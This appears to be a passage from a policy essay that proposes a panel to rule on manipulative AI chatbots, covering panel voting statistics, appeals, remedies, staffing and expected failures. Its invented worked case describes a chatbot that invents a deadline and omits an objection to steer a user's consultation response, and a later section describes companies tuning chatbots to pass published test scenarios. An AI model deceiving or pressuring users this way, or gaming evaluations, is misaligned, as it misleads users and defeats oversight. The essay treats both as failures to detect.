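Suppose each member is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least three of the five are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

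The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five members are right. A panel of seven would reach 87%, which is a small gain for 40% more reading. The gain from having five members depends heavily on their independence:

| Panel | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One member alone | 70% |
| Five independent members | 84% |
| Five who all follow the same draft in 40% of cases | 78% |
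| Five whose shared training makes them all miss the problem in 20% of cases | 79% |
| Five who all copy the same AI model | 70% |

The draft and the model in this table are also right 70% of the time. If all five members follow the draft, or all five follow the model, the panel is right no more often than one person.

With shared training, members are right in 87.5% of the cases they can handle, so each still averages 70% overall, and testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal a problem. But even a panel of 100 could never be right more than 80% of the time, because every member would miss the same 20% of cases.

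A good draft could help. If it were right 90% of the time and members followed it in 40% of cases, the panel would be right 86% of the time. But members would follow a bad draft just as readily, so nobody could tell from their votes whether the draft was good.

AI summaries carry the same risk. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests having models summarise users' appeals for human reviewers, which would save time. The panel's staff can use a model to find and check factual claims, but its members read the conversation itself.

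A ruling's reliability also depends on the size of the majority. If half of all cases are breaches and members judge independently, a 5–0 decision is right about 99% of the time and a 4–1 decision about 93%. A 3–2 decision is right only 70% of the time, no better than one member's opinion. The panel therefore applies a ruling to other conversations only if at least four members agreed.

### Publication, appeal and remedy

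The panel publishes the chatbot's disputed sentences word for word, with any personal details changed, and paraphrases the user's messages, instead of publishing whole conversations, summaries or only its verdicts. It quotes the chatbot because those are the words it is judging, and they usually reveal less about the user than her own messages do. The company and the user get the full reasons.

On appeal, six new members vote without knowing the first result, and the panel counts all 11 votes. A company that had lost 3–2 would need four of the six new votes to win. If every case went through this process and the members were independent, about 92% of the results would be right. The panel could instead copy the ASA's search for serious flaws or NARB's fresh decision. However, a second panel of five would also be right 84% of the time, so letting it replace the first would gain nothing on average.

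Either side can appeal once, and users pay nothing. If important new evidence turns up, the case starts again, because the first five votes rested on an incomplete file. When an appeal changes a ruling, the panel republishes the ruling and clearly explains the change, as the ASA does.

The Oversight Board's powers would be a poor model for the panel's remedy. Its binding decisions apply to single posts, which Meta can restore or remove. A conversation with an AI is over by the time anyone rules on it, so changing the AI system matters more, and the board can only recommend changes of that kind. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that 74% of its 317 recommendations since 2021 are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". Recommendations in the last group may have changed nothing. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says that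 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, but a response can be a refusal.

Companies that join sign a contract to follow the panel's rulings. After a breach, the company has to send the user a correction and, if at least four panel members agreed, fix the behaviour within 20 working days. Staff then retest the chatbot. If it fails, the panel names the company and refers the case to a consumer regulator. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who directs an AI governance group in Washington, as saying that outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". The contract and the referral are meant to supply some of those tools.

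Any restriction stays in force during an appeal, as *Comprehension Audits* also proposes. Some cases need action before the first ruling, such as a chatbot that tells people to stop taking their heart medicine. For these, the panel uses the ASA's check for suspending an ad early, which requires the chair, the chief executive, one independent Council member and one industry member to agree.

### The monthly workload

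Suppose the companies' chatbots have 1,000,000 conversations a month and 1% of them break the code. The filter from the earlier example flags 58,500 conversations, including 9,000 real breaches, and misses the other 1,000. If a careful reader needs six minutes per flagged conversation, reading them all would take 5,850 hours, or a month's work for 39 people at 150 hours each.

A random sample of 1,000 flags takes only 100 hours. It should contain about 154 breaches, and the margin of error is:

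1.96 × √(0.154 × 0.846 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The estimate is therefore accurate to within about two percentage points. Staff could say that between 7,700 and 10,300 of the month's flags were real breaches, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Missed breaches are much harder to count because they are scattered among 941,500 unflagged conversations. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one missed breach and would have a 35% chance of containing none, in which case staff might think the filter was perfect. A sample of 30,000 would contain about 32, and staff could then estimate the number of misses at roughly 650 to 1,350 a month.

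Staff spread this work over a year by reading 2,500 unflagged conversations a month. But the companies may release several new versions in that time, and an average for the year could hide one bad version.

Readers' mistakes also matter more when breaches are rare. If readers wrongly marked one clean conversation in 200, they would mark about 150 of the 30,000, nearly five times the number of real breaches. So two more people read every conversation the first reader marks.

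| Monthly work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged conversations | 1,000 at 6 minutes | 100 |
| Reading unflagged conversations | 2,500 at 6 minutes | 250 |
| Second and third readings | About 215 at 12 minutes | 43 |
| Sorting complaints | 500 at 12 minutes | 100 |
| Preparing new cases | 10 at 25 hours | 250 |
| Preparing old cases for a second decision | 2 at 5 hours | 10 |
| Members' reading and voting | 12 cases × 5 members × 2.5 hours | 150 |
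| **Total** | | **903** |

This needs about five full-time staff, plus one day a month from each of the 20 members. The panel could decide 120 new cases a year, compared with the ASA's 298 formal rulings in 2025. Ten cases a month is one for every 1,000 breaches, so the panel has to choose cases whose rulings will apply to many other conversations.

### One case from start to finish

An invented company, Lindale, runs a general chatbot. In one conversation from the monthly sample, a man called Tom asks for a fair summary of his council's plan to close his road to through traffic, because he is going to respond to the consultation.

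The chatbot gives four arguments for the closure and one against it, which is that some drivers will have longer journeys. It says a similar closure nearby cut injuries by 40%. Tom says he will think about it over the weekend. The chatbot replies that the consultation closes that night and this is his last chance to be heard, then offers to write a response supporting the closure. Tom accepts the offer and sends the response.

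Lindale's logs show that the chatbot had opened the council's page on the plan, which gave a closing date nine days away and included an objection from the ambulance service. Lindale says it never told the chatbot to favour the closure or to hurry anyone, and the chatbot's hidden instructions support this. Staff also find invented deadlines in 40 of the sample's 1,000 flagged conversations, which suggests about 2,300 among all the conversations flagged that month.

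The panel's ruling might read:

> The panel found 5–0 that the false deadline breached the code. Tom had just asked for time to think when the chatbot told him that the consultation closed that night, although it had nine days left. This would probably have led an ordinary person in his position to answer sooner and with less thought. Lindale did not intend this, but the code concerns the likely effect on the user. The panel found 3–2 that the summary was also a breach. Tom asked for a fair summary, and the chatbot left out the ambulance service's objection, which was on the page it had opened. A person who wanted both sides would have expected to hear that emergency vehicles might take longer to arrive, and it could have changed his response. The panel found 5–0 that the injury figure was not a breach, because the difference between the chatbot's 40% and the published study's 36% was unlikely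 to affect anyone's view of the plan. Lindale must send Tom a correction and, within 20 working days, stop the chatbot from stating deadlines that it has not checked. Two members dissented on the summary. They said that the council's page lists 11 arguments, so any short summary would leave some out, and that the chatbot gave a real disadvantage and linked to the page. In their view, the majority made a political choice by picking the objection it finds most serious, and companies will respond by adding weak objections to every answer, which will leave users no better informed.

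The dissenters' objection is reasonable, and staff can test their prediction by comparing the chatbot's summaries from before and after the ruling. Because the vote on the summary was 3–2, that finding applies only to Tom's conversation, while the finding on deadlines applies to all of Lindale's users.

The ruling comes too late to help Tom, since the consultation closed weeks ago. When the company doesn't dispute a plain factual error, it would be better for Lindale to send the correction as soon as staff point out the error.

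### Failures to expect

The panel's standard may drift as members get used to how chatbots talk. To check for this, two of its 12 cases each month are old ones with the names and dates changed, judged by members who have never seen them. Some results will change even if the standard hasn't. Two independent panels that are each right 84% of the time will agree in about 73% of cases, so six or seven of the year's 24 repeats should come out differently.

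Drift would push most of the changed results in the same direction. Suppose seven results changed, all from breach to no breach. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way only about 1 time in 64. Half the old cases must be breaches and half not, because results in a set made up entirely of breaches could change in only one direction.

Repeats measure consistency but not accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work to test their skill. The panel does the same with conversations in which researchers told a chatbot to use a particular tactic and checked that it did.

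Companies will also learn what the panel looks for. A chatbot might stop saying "tonight" and start saying "while you still can". To detect this, staff publish half of their 800 test scenarios and keep the rest secret. If breaches fell from 10% to 2% in the published half but only to 8% in the secret half, Lindale would mostly have learned to pass the published scenarios. The two halves have to be equally difficult, which may be hard to arrange. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the civil liberties group where Bogen works, says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

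The panel and the public may come to understand chatbots differently, so once a year staff rewrite ten decided conversations to protect the users and show each to 200 people who know nothing about the case. Staff ask them what the chatbot told the user and what they would do next. In Tom's case, if most people thought the consultation was still open the next day, the panel would have misread the conversation. If they understood the false deadline but didn't mind it, the ruling could stand, because the survey tests how people understand the words, not whether they approve of them.

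Capture is the hardest failure to detect, because a panel that favoured its funders might do so only by closing complaints early. The obvious way to capture a panel is through its funding. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board's first six years, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies entirely on Meta for any further money. They would require companies to pay into a common fund, with a separate administrator who assigns the work and never pays according to the result. This panel charges each company in advance, based on its number of conversations, and a separate board holds the money.

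The AI persuasion panel publishes its funders' names, the amounts they give, the conditions they attach and its members' own interests. Publishing the names alone isn't enough. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises a UN panel for naming its donors without disclosing the rest.

It also hires an outside auditor to send staff 100 pairs of invented complaints each year. The two complaints in a pair are identical except that one names a large funder and the other a small company. The test stops before staff contact either company. If staff pursued 30 of the complaints about small companies and only 15 about large funders, the gap would be too big to attribute to chance.
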